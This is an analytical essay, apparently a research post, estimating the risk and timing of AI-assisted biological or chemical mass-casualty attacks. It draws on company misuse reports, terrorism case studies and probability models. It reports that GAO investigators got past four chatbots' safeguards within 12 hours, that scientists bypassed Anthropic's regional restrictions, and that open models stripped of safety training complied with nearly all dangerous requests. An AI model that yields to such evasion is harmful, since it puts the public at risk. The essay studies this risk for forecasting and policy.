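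Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, thinks the Journal's article strongly implies that these requests were ordinary uses of ChatGPT, not official exercises. He also notes that the article does not fully explain how OpenAI detected them. A count that excluded hired testers would still include anyone testing the system on their own initiative.

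Detection is hard mainly because the requests are rare. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day, Digi24 reports, or about 900 billion a year. If 300 users each sent ten messages about weapons in a year, those would make up one message in 300 million. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless message in a million would raise 2,500 false alarms a day. A company that had people review them would soon be tempted to make the filter less sensitive, and it would then miss more of the careful users.

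OpenAI told the Journal that it created a system in 2025 to identify users who might be trying to develop biological weapons. The hundreds of requests date from about the same time. Current and former employees of AI companies say that more users are asking how to kill large numbers of people. They may be right, but a company that starts looking for such users will find more of them even if their number stays the same. Later counts will also be hard to compare, because the restrictions that OpenAI announced in October will change what people ask and how they word it.

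Anyone can download an open model and run it on a private computer, where the developer can neither see the requests nor recall the model. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 dangerous requests to 27 AI models, including two open models whose safety training had been removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026).

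Research on Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, suggests that serious attackers have not all moved to such models, and that some still use the best-known products, at least when they expect to get an answer. Antonia Jülich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed 27 former members. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports her finding that the group uses ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, among others, and that both of its factions have set up dedicated AI units.

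### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic has published more about biological misuse than OpenAI has, but its cases differ from OpenAI's. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five biological cases and has no separate category for chemical weapons. The people involved in all five cases were working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions on its models, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

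In one case, a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to AI models passed on a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic's filters blocked the request. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined that work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged gave limited, mostly clerical help. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, with the stated aim of weakening a virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, though one of the researchers asked Claude to keep its descriptions of the work vague.

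These cases don't belong in a count of lone actors who want mass casualties. If there was a plan to do harm, it may have been an institution's rather than the scientist's. Anthropic notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive science. The cases are relevant to the risk from states, which Righetti's model leaves out.

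They don't give a rate either, because Anthropic chose the most notable activity it had found. The closest thing to a count comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, which found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse.

Anthropic also argues that an openly stated wish to do harm is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, because a capable one would present the work as legitimate research. If so, company data are least useful for finding the people most likely to succeed, because a trained virologist's questions look like those of thousands of colleagues. Somebody who announces a plan to poison a city is easy to spot but probably far from able to do it. The argument has limits, since the founders of R.I.S.E. told their recruits what they were planning, and people who talk carelessly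 to friends may well do the same with a chatbot.

### From a question to an attempt

Between a recorded question and an attempt lie several steps, and at each of them some people drop out.

| Step | Who drops out | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody asks about a CBRN weapon | Nearly all users | The number of distinct people who ask, by type of weapon, and the share that the filters miss |
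| The question is serious | Testers, writers, students, the curious | Reviews of each user's whole history, and lists of hired testers |
| The person wants mass casualties | People with one victim in mind, or thinking of suicide | Stated targets, and police interviews |
| Practical work begins | People who only talk or fantasise | Purchases, searches of homes, and follow-up of banned users |
| The work lasts about a month | People who lose interest or get stuck | Court records and longer follow-up |

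OpenAI has part of the data for the first two steps and has published almost none of it. Data for the later steps may not exist. When a company bans an account and tells nobody, it has no way to find out whether the user forgot the idea, moved to another chatbot or started buying equipment. The 200 referrals could be more informative than the bans if police forces recorded what they found and somebody published the totals. Even a sample of 100 users who had asked about biological weapons would show whether any of them had begun practical work.

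For now, a forecaster has to invent the shares. Suppose that OpenAI noticed 300 people in a year, a third of those who asked, so that 900 asked in all. Suppose that 20% were serious, that 10% of those wanted mass casualties, that 10% of those began practical work, and that half of these kept going for a month:

900 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.9 attempts a year

Among a billion users, this gives about one attempt a year, which matches the rate of one per billion people in Righetti's appendix. The match is not evidence that the rate is right, because the result depends on guesses. If the share who were serious, the share who wanted mass casualties and the share who began work were each three times as high, the estimate would be 24 attempts a year, and if each were a third as high, it would be one every thirty years.

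The calculation also leaves out anyone who attempts an attack without consulting a monitored chatbot. Before 2022 that included everyone who made an attempt, and it may still include most of those with scientific training.

AI could change the later steps as well as help companies observe the first. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) examines how chatbots might speed up the move from intent to a workable plot to use a toxin. If they do, the share of askers who begin practical work would rise, and a share measured in 2025 would be too low for later years. Equally, someone a chatbot refuses might give up sooner than someone who found an old manual online.

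### What AI-assisted plotters chose

A few people have gone from asking a chatbot to planning violence, and most of the known ones chose familiar weapons. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 review from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It opens with a teenager in Montreal whom police arrested that August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Earlier examples include the Palm Springs car bomber and a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosives. Former Boko Haram members described using AI to plan attacks, maintain weapons and make more powerful explosive devices.

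Tech Against Terrorism, which looked beyond Europe and North America, found 30 cases in which AI had assisted terrorist plots, with more than 70 deaths in total. At least a dozen of those deaths came from a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, where one of the plotters had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. The other 29 cases therefore averaged about two deaths each, and some of those deaths would surely have happened without AI. The German broadcaster DW cites experts who say that a would-be terrorist can easily find bomb-making information elsewhere online.

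The case closest to a mass-casualty CBRN attack is also from India, where in 2025 the authorities arrested a doctor and accused him of planning to attack crowded places in major cities with ricin. According to Inc., which cites the Indian Express, investigators recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. If the accusation is true, he had medical training, mass-casualty intent and an AI system, and he still chose a toxin that people without training have made. The report of his arrest does not establish what ChatGPT told him or whether it helped.

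These choices fit the older finding that lone actors match their plans to their abilities. They also fit the view that few people want an epidemic, since most of these plotters used a chatbot to plan a bombing or a shooting. But the plotters may have settled for these plans because the chatbots refused to help with anything more ambitious.

In the spring of 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as attackers and sought help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They got past each chatbot's safeguards in less than 12 hours and put together plans that the GAO considered largely viable, drawing partly on outside sources and their own experience (MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026)). The investigators didn't want to hurt anyone, so the test gives some idea of how much refusals limit access but is no evidence about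 intent. It covered an explosive device and an attack on the power grid, not biological or chemical weapons, for which companies say they have their strongest filters. It also didn't compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes. A persistent plotter could probably have got some help with a bomb, but it remains unclear whether the same is true of a virus.

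No public source appears to confirm a mass-casualty CBRN attack that anyone carried out with AI help, although investigators might not always learn that an attacker had used AI. The record is still very short. From July 2025, when OpenAI first rated a product "High" for biological and chemical risk, to November 2026 is about 1.3 years, and the rule for zero events gives an upper limit of

3 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.3 attacks a year

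Hardly anyone expected attacks as often as that. Projects that take months may also have begun in that time without yet coming to light.

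## From a yearly rate to a date

Little more than a year without an AI-assisted catastrophe is too short a record to show when one will become likely, so a forecaster has to work out the date from an estimated yearly risk. Righetti's central estimate is that the yearly risk of a lone actor causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% without AI to 1.05% with strong AI help and no added safeguards. He was describing hypothetical systems, so the waiting times below start in whatever year AI first gives that much help.

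If the yearly risk *p* never changes, the chance of at least one epidemic within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The median wait is the number of years after which an epidemic is as likely as not to have happened. Setting the chance to one half gives

*n* = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.69 ÷ *p*

The table applies both formulas to the central estimate and to the ends of Righetti's 90% interval.

| Yearly risk with AI help | Chance within ten years | Median wait |
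|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (low end) | 1.5% | about 460 years |
| 1.05% (central) | 10% | about 66 years |
| 12.75% (high end) | 74% | about 5 years |

A median of 66 years puts the first epidemic in the 2090s, but only as a very weak prediction. At 1.05% a year, there is a 10% chance that it comes within ten years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 218. If the risk is constant and known, the median wait will still be 66 years after thirty years without an epidemic. The chance of an epidemic within a stated period is usually more useful than a single date.

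### If the risk keeps growing

A constant risk is an odd assumption for a technology that changes every few months. Suppose instead that the expected number of epidemics a year starts at *λ* and doubles every *d* years. The expected number over the first *n* years is then

*μ* = *λd* × (2^(*n*/*d*) − 1) ÷ ln 2

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*μ*). That chance reaches one half when *μ* equals ln 2, so the median wait is

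*n* = *d* × log₂(1 + (ln 2)² ÷ (*λd*))

For a rate that starts at 0.15% and doubles every year, this gives log₂(1 + 0.48 ÷ 0.0015) ≈ 8.3 years.

| How the risk changes from 0.15% a year | Chance within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1.5% | about 460 years |
| Doubles every five years | 3% | about 30 years |
| Doubles every two years | 13% | about 15 years |
| Doubles every year | 89% | about 8 years |
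| Doubles every year up to 1.05%, then stays there | 8% | about 68 years |

The yearly doubling is only an illustration, because nobody has measured a doubling time for this risk. By the end of the median wait, the rate would be about 48% a year, more than 300 times its starting value. In Righetti's model, that would require AI to make nearly half of the 220 million people capable, even at the higher attempt rates he assumes with AI help. His scenario stops at a sevenfold rise. The last two rows of the table have the same rates for almost three years, but their medians are 60 years apart, so we couldn't tell from a few years of rapid growth how close the danger is.

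Growth in the yearly risk also changes which errors matter. If the risk is constant, an estimate that is ten times too high makes the expected wait ten times too short. If the risk doubles every year, the same error moves the median date by only 3.3 years, because that is how long a tenfold rise takes. An error in the doubling time affects the date much more, and the doubling time depends partly on whether more people attempt attacks as they become easier.

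### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows that the risk would be 1.05%. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 10% to the low end of the interval, 80% to the central estimate and 10% to the high end. The chance of an epidemic within ten years is the weighted average of the three ten-year chances:

0.1 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 74% ≈ 16%

The central estimate alone gave a ten-year chance of 10%. Almost half of the 16% comes from the high rate, which the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. The weights are rough, and may be too small for the low and high rates. A standard rule for summarising a distribution by its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles assigns 18.5% to each of the outer two, which would raise the ten-year chance to about 20%.

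This uncertainty brings the early dates forward much more than the median. The wait until the chance reaches 10% falls from ten years to less than six, while the median falls only from 66 years to about 64. Very long waits also become more likely, because the true rate may be at the low end.

When the rate is uncertain, quiet years are evidence that it is low. After ten of them, the weight on the high rate should fall from 10% to 3%, and the forecast for the following year from 2.1% to 1.3%. This reasoning holds only while AI systems stay much the same, because ten quiet years with weak systems are little evidence that the rate would be low with a strong one.

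The date may also never come. Righetti gives only a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic from those designs can never pass 40%, and a median date requires 50%. Allowing for this lowers the ten-year chance only slightly, from 8.6% to 8.0% on his unrounded figures. But it undermines the 66-year median, unless somebody finds a new design that works.

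### Delays, and harm that comes early

These waits start on the capability date, as if the risk rose to its new level that day. It would probably rise later or more slowly, mainly because of safeguards on hosted models, which people can use only through a company's service. If safeguards cut the yearly risk to 0.33%, as in the earlier invented example, the median wait would be about 210 years.

Preparing an attack also takes time. Aum spent five years on its weapons before it attacked the Tokyo subway. An AI system might shorten the planning, but the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) says the gap between what AI can compute and what it can carry out in a physical laboratory is still a significant constraint. If every project took a year, each date above would be a year later, and the ten-year chance at a yearly rate of 1.05% would fall from 10%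 to 9%. The added year matters much more if the median is eight years than if it is 66.

Failed attempts and arrests also delay harm, but the 1.05% already allows for them, so adding more years for them would count them twice. They might also serve as warnings. With AI help, the model's central values give 0.056 attempts a year by capable people, so the median wait for the first attempt is about 12 years. That attempt has about an 80% chance of causing no epidemic, but much of that 80% comes from the possibility that no known design works. If one does work, Righetti's figures imply that the first attempt has about a 40% chance of causing an epidemic, and a failed attempt might never be discovered.

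Harm can also come before the capability date. Company thresholds for known weapons mostly concern people with little or basic training, and a skilled person may need much less help. If AI doubled biology PhDs' success in the laboratory but helped no one else, the yearly risk in the model would rise from 0.16% to 0.28%, and no test on novices would detect the change. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI help for experts, so some of this rise may already have happened.

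Cruder weapons could cause a catastrophe even earlier, depending on what counts as one. Righetti counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. Anterola and colleagues point out that recent AI laws in California and New York set a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars in damage. The Tokyo attack probably met that threshold three decades ago, depending on which injuries count as serious. A forecast for a disaster of that size therefore doesn't have to assume that an AI system must first be able to help a novice make a virus.

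### When anyone can download the model

Forecasters need one date for when a dangerous capability appears in hosted models and another for when it appears in open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. They usually estimate the open-weight date by adding an average lag to the hosted date.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

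The four-month lag depends on a generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the simulated scores that Epoch AI uses to represent uncertainty. When an open model had to have the higher central score, the average lag was six months, but individual lags can be longer. The Chinese developer Moonshot did not pass the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, until Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later.

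Epoch AI warns that its estimate probably understates the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and leading companies don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise the four-month estimate to nearly eight months.

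The lag is even less certain for biology, because the index measures general ability and lags differ by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, in an October 2026 finding, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. NTI expects data shortages to widen the gap between open and proprietary AI in biology, which suggests a longer lag there.

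Biology tests could be used to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones in that field. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models on biology, found in April 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio's dashboard now covers models from nine companies over more than three years, and someone could use it to find how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. But those scores do not measure how much a model helps a novice in the lab.

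If the general lag did apply to biology, open models would have matched the ChatGPT agent of July 2025 by about November 2025, or by March 2026 with an eight-month lag. OpenAI rated that agent "High" only as a precaution, so an open model that matched it would not necessarily be dangerous.

Over a decade, the length of the lag matters much less than whether anyone releases an open model that catches up at all. If safeguards hold the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.33% until such a model appears, and the risk is 1.05% afterwards, the ten-year chance of an epidemic is 9.8% with a four-month lag and 8.7% with a two-year lag. If no such model ever appeared, it would be 3.3%.

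### Warnings whose dates have passed

Long before modern AI, people were estimating when mass-casualty attacks might happen. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives 85 security experts' estimates of how likely four kinds of attack were, anywhere in the world. Lugar chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee at the time.

| Attack | Within five years: median (average) | Within ten years: median (average) |
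|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Biological terrorism with numerous deaths | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Chemical terrorism with numerous deaths | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

Lugar put the combined risk of any such attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten, but cautioned that he had not run a scientific poll. Nearly two decades later, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reported in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of the attacks had happened. They also could not work out where the combined figures came from. Treating the four risks as independent and compounding their medians gives 48% and 67%, which may be how Lugar got his figures, although he wrote that the risks were not independent and that nobody could combine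 them that way.

The forecasts failed less badly than it seems. In December 2009, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid. But someone who gives a dirty bomb a 27% chance thinks there probably won't be one, and even the combined estimate of 70% left a 30% chance of ten years without an attack.

Twenty years is a stronger test, though the experts forecast only ten. If the combined risk had been 50% in every five-year period, the chance of four quiet periods in a row would have been about 6%. For a nuclear attack, at the median estimate of 10%, it would have been 66%. Booker and colleagues call the experts poor predictors and conclude that the vast majority should not have answered above about 10%. That seems too harsh, because by their own calculation there would still be a 52% chance of four quiet periods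 if the risk were 15%. Their illustrative update for the absence of attacks lowered the average five-year estimate for a nuclear attack only from 16.4% to 12.8%.

The answers themselves give better reasons to doubt the survey. About 12% of them fell between 50% and 59%, compared with around 4% in each neighbouring band, which suggests that many respondents wrote 50% when they had no idea. The median estimate for a chemical attack was the same over ten years as over five. Almost four-fifths of respondents thought their country spent too little on stopping the spread of such weapons, and none thought it spent too much. They may have been right, but such a group was unlikely to underestimate the danger. Later writers mostly ignored these problems. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey and classed 105 as uncritical.

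Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, is much more scornful of such forecasts. He argues that the fear that followed the 2001 anthrax letters was self-reinforcing. Official assessments, he writes, modelled how a high-quality biological agent would spread without discussing who could have made it. People who treat the date when AI could help with an attack as the date of a disaster make a similar mistake when they leave out who would use that help.

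The absence of the attacks predicted in 2005 is still weak evidence about AI, because the experts were not forecasting the effects of a tool that could teach laboratory skills to millions of people. Prevention may also have stopped some attacks. Lugar published the survey to win support for securing weapons and materials, and nobody can say how many attacks that work prevented. A similar period without an epidemic could not refute Righetti's estimate of 1.05% a year either, since the rule for zero events needs about 285 such years to exclude it. Testing his estimate would depend mostly on evidence from laboratory trials and recorded attempts.

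### Setting a date for safeguards

The forecast date of the first catastrophe shouldn't determine when safeguards must be ready. The median wait of 66 years runs into the 2090s, but a catastrophe could happen in any year before then. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 0.9 percentage points of risk a year from the start. If safeguards that could have removed all of that added risk arrive six months late, the delay adds about a 0.45% chance of an epidemic.

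This is the main argument for using the capability date as the deadline. Companies can also roughly observe that date by testing a model. Anterola and colleagues would prefer thresholds based on expected harm, but capability is the practical trigger while the biological evidence is too thin to set them. If the risk were doubling every year, a company that waited for better evidence about intent could also use up much of its remaining time.

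The argument against using a capability date is that it does not distinguish a small danger from a large one. The date also depends on how the threshold is worded. Anterola and colleagues show this for cyberattacks, where OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do and Google DeepMind's concerns additional expected harm, so a model can cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. A company that acts as a precaution may start years before its model gives real help, and its filters will block some biologists' legitimate questions. People may also stop listening to warnings if deadlines keep passing without a disaster.

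How much these objections matter depends on the cost of the safeguard. Righetti values the additional expected deaths at about $100 billion a year. Safeguards that removed four-fifths of the additional risk would then be worth about $80 billion a year, or $8 billion if all his attempt rates are ten times too high. Filters on hosted models probably cost less than either amount, and a company can loosen them if they prove unnecessary. The capability date is therefore a reasonable deadline for them. A permanent ban on open-weight models might cost more than $8 billion a year in lost research and business, so whether it is worthwhile could depend on the attempt rate.

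Protections that take years to build have to be started before the capability date. Suppose that governments needed two years to set up thorough screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and that an open model followed the first dangerous hosted model by four months. To be ready for the open model, governments would have to start 20 months before the hosted model reached the threshold, relying on a forecast of what AI would be able to do. With an eight-month lag, they would still have to start 16 months before.
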